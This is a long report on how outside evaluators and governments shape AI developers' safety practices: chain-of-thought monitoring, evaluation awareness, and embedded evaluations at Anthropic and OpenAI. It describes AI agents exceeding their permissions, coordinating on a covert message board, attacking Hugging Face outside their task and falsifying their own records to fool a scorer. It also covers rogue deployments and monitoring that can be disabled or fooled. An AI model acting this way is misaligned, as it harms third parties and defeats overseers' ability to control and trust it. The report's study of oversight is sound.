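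Governments can also contribute knowledge that a developer lacks. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a program that helps identify people who try to misuse Claude for nuclear weapons work. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, and was already using it when it announced the project. Much of the information needed to tell dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones is presumably secret, so Anthropic would have struggled to build the program alone.

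### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Apollo's study depended on reading the models' chain of thought, the text in which many current models work through a problem in ordinary language before they answer. A second program can read this text and flag it if, for example, the model writes that it intends to cheat.

In July 2025 about 40 researchers argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that developers should take care to preserve the ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. The researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, as well as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper gives two reasons why this text is informative. Models based on the usual design have to write down intermediate steps on sufficiently hard problems, because the text serves as their working memory.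 They often do so on easier problems too, even though they don't need to.

Developers could accidentally lose the ability to detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. If training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. New designs might also let models do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read. The researchers therefore asked developers to measure how well a monitor can predict misbehaviour from the reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to deploy it. For example, a company might go back to an earlier checkpoint if the reasoning became less informative later in training. The researchers did not ask developers to promise to preserve this ability unconditionally, because they thought that supervising a model's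 reasoning directly might sometimes make the model safer overall.

The authors signed as individuals, so the paper did not commit any company to anything. Two of the companies have since taken public positions. In September 2025 OpenAI urged developers to keep reasoning transparent until better methods exist, and said it was promoting this across the industry. On 5 December 2025 Anthropic added a paragraph on the subject to the system card of Claude Opus 4.5. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the paragraph clarified that the company had "continued our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". If the practice predates the July paper, the paper cannot have caused it, but it may have prompted Anthropic to state it publicly.

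Anthropic then failed to keep to the practice. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, collected the incidents from Anthropic's reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the system that assigns rewards. The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, much smaller error of the same kind, which Anthropic had noticed and reported, had also affected Opus 4.6.

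Redwood estimates that checking a sample of 100 training episodes would probably have exposed the larger error within a few hours of work, and that a process to prevent such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It admits it is guessing about what happened inside the company. It also points out that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models did not rely much on readable reasoning, so the company had not made this a priority. By the strict definition of adoption, Anthropic had announced the practice without fully adopting it. Redwood believes OpenAI has done better, partly because it has heard that staff there keep putting a lot of effort into checking.

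Avoiding these errors may not be enough to keep models' reasoning informative. OpenAI's anti-scheming training taught models how to reason about the rules, so it shaped the same text that researchers then read to judge the models' intentions. Newer models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) found that developers may be able to preserve informative reasoning by training for it directly, but it doesn't establish whether the improvement survives further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

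### Methods that developers left unused

In May 2026 Singapore brought together researchers from developers, governments, universities and nonprofits to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, contributed to the resulting report, the 2026 Singapore Consensus. It concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It says that inventing better methods will not be enough, because developers lack sufficient incentives to adopt the best available practices and nobody holds them to account when they don't.

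"Many" is vague, and it reflects the judgement of a large drafting group, not a count. But the report's example of sexual images of children and fake nude images of real people is fairly convincing. According to the report, the science in this area is comparatively mature, and the main obstacles are that companies have not agreed on standards or adopted the tools. A lack of research can't easily explain that. A company bears the cost of these tools, while most of the harm from leaving them out falls on people who are not its customers.

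Sometimes a developer has a method but applies it too narrowly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company has since extended its monitoring to most of the other ways its staff use AI agents internally. It evidently knew how to do this before the incidents. The extension might not have prevented them, as they took place in systems run by outside partners, but Anthropic also did not ask those partners to commit to a set of precautions until afterwards.

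In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its unit that worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people (Zhu, *OpenAI collaborates with US AI Safety Institute for early safety testing*). Because the unit was internal, this was not a rejection of outsiders' work. A few months later, chief executive Sam Altman announced that the US AI Safety Institute would get early access to OpenAI's next major model. Government testing can find flaws in an existing model, but it can't replace long-term research on how to control future ones.

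### What made adoption more likely

Successes are more likely to be published than failures, which limits any comparison of these cases. A company that fixes a flaw within a day has good reason to write about it, as do the people who found the flaw, but when a developer ignores a proposal, usually neither side says anything. Anthropic's training errors are public only because the company reported them. The cases can therefore suggest what helps, but they can't show how often outsiders try and fail.

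Whether a safety measure makes the product worse seems to matter a lot. Inoculation prompting adds a sentence or two to training prompts and changes nothing that a customer sees. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they used it on clean data, although in one test the model became worse at following instructions. Fixing a security hole makes the product better. The anti-scheming principles could annoy customers if they make a model refuse whenever it is in doubt, and there is less evidence that OpenAI put them into a product. Developers can keep readable reasoning out of the reward fairly easily, but it would be harder for them to turn down a more capable design because nobody can read its reasoning. A promise not to train on the chain of thought doesn't cover that.

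In all four cases the developer's own staff took part, as authors or testing partners, so none shows a company adopting a method just from reading a paper by strangers. The work by Tan's group came closest, but a team with Anthropic staff was working on the same idea at the same time. Employees who help to develop a method can explain it to colleagues, adapt it to the company's systems and argue for it when people are busy. Their involvement also makes it harder to credit the outsiders, and it probably favours proposals that somebody at the company already likes.

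People who move between the groups may help in a similar way. Anthropic's fellowships gave outside researchers a route to its staff, and Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, worked on model testing for the US government. Such people plausibly know whom to call and what a developer will consider practical. But the published accounts don't show that any particular move led to a particular safeguard, so this is the weakest of the explanations.

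The access outsiders needed depended on the work. Researchers could develop inoculation prompting with small open-weight models and an ordinary fine-tuning service. Apollo needed access to the models' private reasoning, and the government institutes needed access to unreleased safeguards and months of contact with the engineers who could change them. Anthropic concluded from its year with the institutes that deeper access helped testers find more sophisticated flaws, and that a long collaboration uncovered problems a single evaluation would probably have missed.

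## What can outsiders learn by testing models from outside the company?

British and American government testers found flaws in ChatGPT and Claude partly because the companies gave them access to unreleased safeguards and less protected models. Most outside researchers get far less access. What they can learn depends on which version of a model they can test, which safeguards it has, and what the company tells them about it.

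### Levels of access

Anyone with an account can test whether an ordinary user could talk a released chatbot into explaining how to grow a dangerous virus. But these testers can't find out what the model could do if its filters failed, because they only have access to the model with its filters in place. Public use also provides evidence because there is so much of it. When METR reviewed the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it drew some of its confidence from the weeks the public had already spent using the model.

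Some evaluators get a model before its release, usually through an API, which lets a program send requests to the model. Their access may last from less than a week to more than 20 business days. METR had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026 and could read the model's reasoning. Evaluators with this kind of access can learn whether a new model is a big improvement on earlier ones. For example, METR concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify.

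Testing from outside the company often can't show the most a model is capable of. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. METR could not estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities without writing more hard tasks. It judged the model to be roughly in line with the existing trend, and a little extra information from Anthropic supported this judgment.

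By September METR was relying mainly on information from Anthropic. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, supplemented by METR's own tests. Anthropic could also edit the published summary, although METR signed off on the final text. METR's questions were also narrow, and in its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 it wrote that it had not tried to assess the model's alignment or verify whether Anthropic was complying with its own safety thresholds.

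Evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect. If a developer sees the questions in a private test, those questions may end up in its training data, and a later model may then do well without being more capable or safer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that testing arrangements have to protect both sides' confidential information.

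A developer can also provide a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet but not Claude, and the other could use Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Claude scored 25%, while the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high and below Anthropic's threshold for concern of 2.8 times. All participants still made critical errors.

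A trial like this helps testers estimate how much the model would assist a novice if every safeguard failed, but they have to test the real product to find out how often the safeguards would fail. The trial's results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6, its most capable model when it published the report.

Developers also use their best models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. Testing these models can show what the AI agents already working in a company can do, but not which systems staff let those agents access or whether anyone would notice if an agent misbehaved.

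Outsiders also need the company's non-public documents, which let them check whether the evidence behind a safety claim supports it. For its March review of sabotage risk, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But the company chooses what to hand over, so reviewers can't tell from the documents whether anything is missing, and they mostly have to trust that the company's answers are honest.

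### Testing without an agreement

Researchers who have no agreement with a developer can test only the public product, and even that is risky. To learn whether a chatbot's refusals hold up, they have to try to get around them, which looks just like misuse to the company. The terms of service may forbid such testing, the company can close the researcher's account, and the researcher may also fear a lawsuit, for instance under laws against unauthorised access to computers. Gary Marcus and Reid Southen wrote in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024 that the image-generation company Midjourney banned Southen after he published evidence that its product reproduced scenes from films, and banned him again when he opened a new account.

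In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect people from legal action if they test a model in good faith and in the public interest, and follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop the company from closing their accounts for such testing.

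Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves. A researcher can't rely much on a promise that the company may interpret as it likes after seeing embarrassing results.

Attackers can also call themselves researchers, which makes the proposal difficult to apply. A company that stopped banning suspicious accounts altogether would make real misuse easier, so it would need a way to tell researchers from attackers. This is manageable for testers the company already knows, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It is harder for graduate students the company doesn't know, who are among the people the proposal was meant to help.

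A year later Longpre led another proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), about what should happen after someone finds a flaw. Software companies have had routines for this for decades, but a person who finds a flaw in an AI model may not know whom to tell, or whether the company will treat the report as an admission of wrongdoing. The same flaw may also affect several companies. A prompt that gets past one chatbot's refusals often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed.

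Under the proposal, researchers would describe flaws in a standard form so that companies could reproduce and rank them quickly. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, not only classic security holes, and that protect the people who report them. A coordinating centre would then pass each report to every company it concerns.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and the other signatories of the EU Code's safety chapter have since accepted its rule against retaliation, which is similar to the legal safe harbour. They signed to comply with European law, so Longpre's proposals may have had little influence on their decision. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the filters that guard against chemical and biological weapons, which is useful but much narrower than a programme open to any serious flaw.

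### How METR checked Anthropic's argument about automated research

A model that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up AI development so much that nobody could control the dangers. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because it could not yet replace even an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic's automated tests had become poor evidence that Opus 4.6 was less capable than an entry-level researcher. A score below 0.6 on one suite of research tasks was supposed to rule out that the model was as good as one, but it scored 0.613. On another suite, it reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level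 researcher within three months, and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. One of its main objections was that the lowest probability staff could choose as an answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was an alarming 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero.

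METR also doubted that staff could judge this well. In an experiment it ran in early 2025, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. Anthropic's staff faced a harder question, since they had to guess what the model could do with tools that did not yet exist.

The survey's wording may have pushed staff towards reassuring answers. It opened with a statement that the company would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered both the wording and the small sample minor problems.

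A more serious problem was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Five of the 16 staff had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either meant a different threshold or become more sceptical on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It saw no sign of strong pressure, but pointed out that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than in a survey. It then learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 people had put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one had not answered.

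Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument because, as METR noted, AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers entirely. Progress could still become dangerously fast if AI agents wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without arguing that automation would become dangerous in AI research first.

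METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence outside the original Risk Report. METR's own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in the Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed.

The review took about two months. Anthropic shared further documents on 6 March, and METR sent it a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft in April. On 27 April METR delivered two versions of the review, both of which it later published. One addressed the Risk Report as it stood, and the other allowed for two corrections that METR expected. Anthropic was expected to make clear that one person had never answered, and that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, a word the Risk Report had left out.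 The updated version drops METR's objections on these two points and keeps the rest.

These corrections were small and left the main argument as weak as before. Still, an ordinary reader could not have asked for the more important one, because METR learned of the missing answer only through its correspondence with Anthropic. The company's system card had disclosed that five people first answered differently. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, but it let METR publish it without removing anything. METR wants to limit this right in future to removing sensitive information.

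METR also recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1%. In November, after getting much deeper access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk covered in the August edition was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

### The Frontier Risk Report

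Outsiders who review one company's argument mostly accept that company's choice of questions. METR chose its own questions for the Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which assessed the situation at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could begin to act against them, whether the agents had any motive to do so, and whether the companies would stop them.

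According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used AI agents internally. METR could read the models' reasoning as they worked. The companies also described their monitoring, and METR learned privately of incidents in which agents had misbehaved. Anthropic went further than the others by letting a METR researcher spend some weeks inside the company attacking its monitoring software.

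METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

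To assess ability, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The results were mixed. Agents finished projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, such as rewriting an existing program or looking for security flaws. They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

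"Motive" here means wanting to finish a task, or to look as if one has. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions for this reason. METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this pattern, and suggests that an agent can do serious damage without seeking power.

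METR found that the companies' monitoring had detected many harmful actions, but that it varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Reading the models' reasoning seemed likely to catch such behaviour, because the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. METR tested this reliance by measuring how the models did on four benchmarks without reasoning. Outsiders can't establish from prompts alone that a model is unable to carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, but METR also had information about the models' architecture, which indicated that this was true of all four companies' most capable models.

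METR also had to rely on some statements it could not easily check. The companies said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. The word "intentionally" matters because Anthropic had accidentally exposed some models' reasoning to the system that assigns rewards.

The companies kept some control over what the public could read. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's own announcement, explains that METR wrote a private report for each company. The company could then approve which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control. METR stated its main conclusion for AI companies in general, not for each of the four. This probably made it easier for competitors to take part. But readers can't tell from the conclusion which company was most at risk, and a company with bad results could share the blame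 with the other three.

### What a test of the finished model misses

Most outside testing takes place shortly before a release. By then, a model may have learned during training to hide its intentions, and the company's staff may have used it for weeks. Outsiders may also test a version that is not the final one. For its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR used a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". It wrote the observations on 23 September 2026 and published them on 9 November.

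The UK's AI Security Institute suggests testing a model when it outperforms the best previous one, whether during training or afterwards, and again when the company makes a significant change, such as connecting it to web search. Developments elsewhere could also justify another test, because someone may find a new way to get better performance from an old model.

Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine the training run. It concedes that a developer will always know more about its own training than an outsider. But it argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that an outside organisation could develop those skills by working with several developers. The organisation could also review confidential details and publish only its conclusion. Apollo adds that this would work only if many developers agreed, since working with one company would not give evaluators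 enough experience. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has a financial interest in the proposal, but its argument about expertise is reasonable.

Models can often tell when someone is testing them. Better timing would not solve this problem, which had already complicated the anti-scheming study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. In May 2026, Apollo warned that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless during an evaluation and behave differently once people rely on it.

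Recent models seem to recognise tests more often. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators looked at the model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and a judge scored whether it was treating the situation as a test in a way that affected a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of the conversations with Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

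These figures don't show how much better or worse the model behaves as a result. A model might act more cautiously because it thinks it is being watched, or more recklessly because it thinks the situation isn't real. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect, which leaves readers unsure how far to discount the rest of its results.

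Outside evaluators are worse placed to find out whether a model recognizes a test. Through an API they can at best read what the model writes, so they miss any recognition it doesn't put into words. Apollo therefore asks for access to models' internals as well. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that even well-connected evaluators such as Apollo, METR and the US government's CAISI lack the time and model access for rigorous testing.

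## What have evaluators found when working inside a company?

To see firsthand how a developer uses and supervises its AI agents, outside evaluators have to work inside the company. In these embedded evaluations, they usually work in the company's offices, where they can use internal systems, read documents and question staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving them employee-like access, comparable to that of the company's own staff who do similar risk assessments.

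Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers have long had inspectors on their premises, but no leading AI developer had hosted an embedded evaluation before 2026. One reason to work on site is that a company that would never send its most sensitive data to a nonprofit may let the nonprofit's staff read it under supervision in the company's building. Charnock and colleagues also expect on-site evaluators to follow up on surprises more easily, though they warn that visitors may come across secrets unrelated to their work.

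The first embedded evaluation took place in March 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic and found several previously unknown weaknesses in part of the company's internal monitoring of its AI agents. The second evaluation followed a serious incident at OpenAI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Around 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular security flaw and retrieve a "flag", arbitrary data that proves it got in. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

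Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw did not give an attacker a way in. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of the others there. One agent began leaving messages in the store. When another found them, it wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that used the board by 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

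About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. The company's forensic analysis, which The Decoder reported, found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI later said that the incident had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

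### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but ended up spending six days there in total. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August, when they asked how the company had put together the data it gave them, and again for 15 and 16 August, when it gave them a fuller set. By the end they had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and private reasoning.

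The extra visits allowed the investigators to correct mistakes. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, referred to a phase of a large project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to an agent that had organised much of the others' work.

The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Early reports said they wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR found that they had worked out how to generate the flags for all their tasks within hours of setting up the message board. They held back because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. As far as METR knows, OpenAI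 had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Guarding the answers more closely would therefore probably not have prevented the attack.

The transcripts showed that the agents were surprisingly organised. While active, the agent called PHASEONE gave out about 10% of the assignments on the board, and agents that received one often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the group. Agents also joined the attack on Hugging Face after writing in their reasoning that it was outside the scope of their task.

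The agents also put a lot of work into falsifying or deleting their own records to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained something false, although always on a small scale. Investigators depend on these records, so this could become a serious problem if agents get better at tampering with them. In October, METR recommended that companies treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

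Remote testing would have missed nearly all of this. METR had published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, less than two weeks before the incident, but the prototype that did most of the damage was never on sale. Testing one agent at a time also doesn't reveal what a thousand of them will do when they find each other. OpenAI could in principle have sent the transcripts to METR's offices, but it seems very unlikely that a developer would send out over a thousand unredacted records of its models' private reasoning.

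OpenAI limited the investigators to seven questions about a period ending on 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They could not, for instance, put the prototype back in the same situation with different instructions to see whether it would attack again.

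The investigators also had far more data than three people could read, so they used about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Figures such as the 700 attackers are therefore estimates. Some relevant messages and activity were missing from the data.

METR's investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they write that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive conclusions. OpenAI limited direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty, whereas the private version had more than a hundred, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

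It is less clear what OpenAI changed as a result. The company and the investigators published separate reports on 26 August, of 37 and 91 pages respectively according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI wrote that the investigators' work had informed its own analysis, and that it had brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to help identify changes to its technology and procedures. But the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and they had no mandate to judge the fixes. Their findings explain why the agents attacked, but not whether OpenAI has made another attack less likely.

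### What the companies promised in September

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed that every leading developer commit to giving "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and named METR as an example. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and their training processes. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He added that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now." SE Gyges (2026) quotes the passage in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* to argue that METR is too close to Anthropic to do this job.

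Sources differ on how much Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. Charnock and colleagues write that he also committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, write only that he "supported the idea". The difference matters because a company can support an idea without ever acting on it. OpenAI did at least name its embedded assessors in November. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded evaluation.

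The third promise came on 29 September, when six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out that it creates no legally binding rules. According to Anthropic's summary, the signatories "pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators".

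That is much weaker than Amodei's pledge. It does not mention employee-like access, and a company could presumably satisfy it by hiring an auditor to read its documents once a year. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Anthropic was the first to report progress, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, but evaluators would see that information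 and publish their conclusions.

A week later, METR published the results of a pilot at OpenAI. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks on it. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that the pilot had uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's largest embedded evaluation so far ran from 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, each improvement could make the next one come sooner.

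METR's evaluation of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators had free access to Anthropic's models, which they used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic showed them test scores for unreleased models, how much computing power it used for different kinds of training, its own estimates of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. In the spring, METR had worked from outside the company to review Anthropic's claims about automated research, and the central evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

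METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate applies to "well-specified tasks", which a program or another model can grade. Progress may have been slower on messier work, where a good result is hard to define.

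Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Only the first explanation would weaken METR's main conclusion.

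METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. The figure refers to the increase in speed, not to the share of research that AI does. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

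METR said it could confidently rule out one obvious alternative explanation, that Anthropic had simply used more computing power to train its models, which normally makes them better. It also found no bottleneck on progress, such as a shortage of computing power or data. According to Chan and Huamani, METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

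Outsiders could have learned some of this without working inside a company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's publications had already implied a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and later about 1.7 times. He was surprised that METR's staff were surprised. Greenblatt, who had worked on the OpenAI investigation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

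But Mowshowitz also explains that the internal scores of unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue this. Remote testers could not have obtained the unreleased models' scores, and they would have had to guess at the figures for computing power, which Anthropic regards as commercially sensitive.

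### The two versions of the August Risk Report

While METR was at Anthropic, the company published its August Risk Report, which also discussed how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could compare the public version with a private one, and Brinsa (2026) quotes both in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

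The two versions do not quite contradict each other, since a central estimate just below 2 is still below 2, but the public version left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was about it. Someone who read only the public version could reasonably have assumed a speed-up of 1.4 or 1.5. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

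The difference also affects how one reads Anthropic's safety policy. METR thought the company's July models had plausibly crossed the policy's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, went further after reading it alongside the policy, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. Anthropic had updated the threshold since its previous Risk Report, which makes comparisons with earlier reviews difficult.

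This is probably the clearest example so far of something only an insider could have found. A remote reviewer can criticise the reasoning in a published document, as METR did in the spring, but can't tell that the company has written something different in private.

It is harder to say what Anthropic changed after METR's assessment. A developer can patch a vulnerability, but the obvious responses to this assessment would be to word the next Risk Report differently or to slow down. While the assessment was under way, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, so METR's findings supported what he was already saying in public. Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about the findings.

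### The evidence that readers can't see

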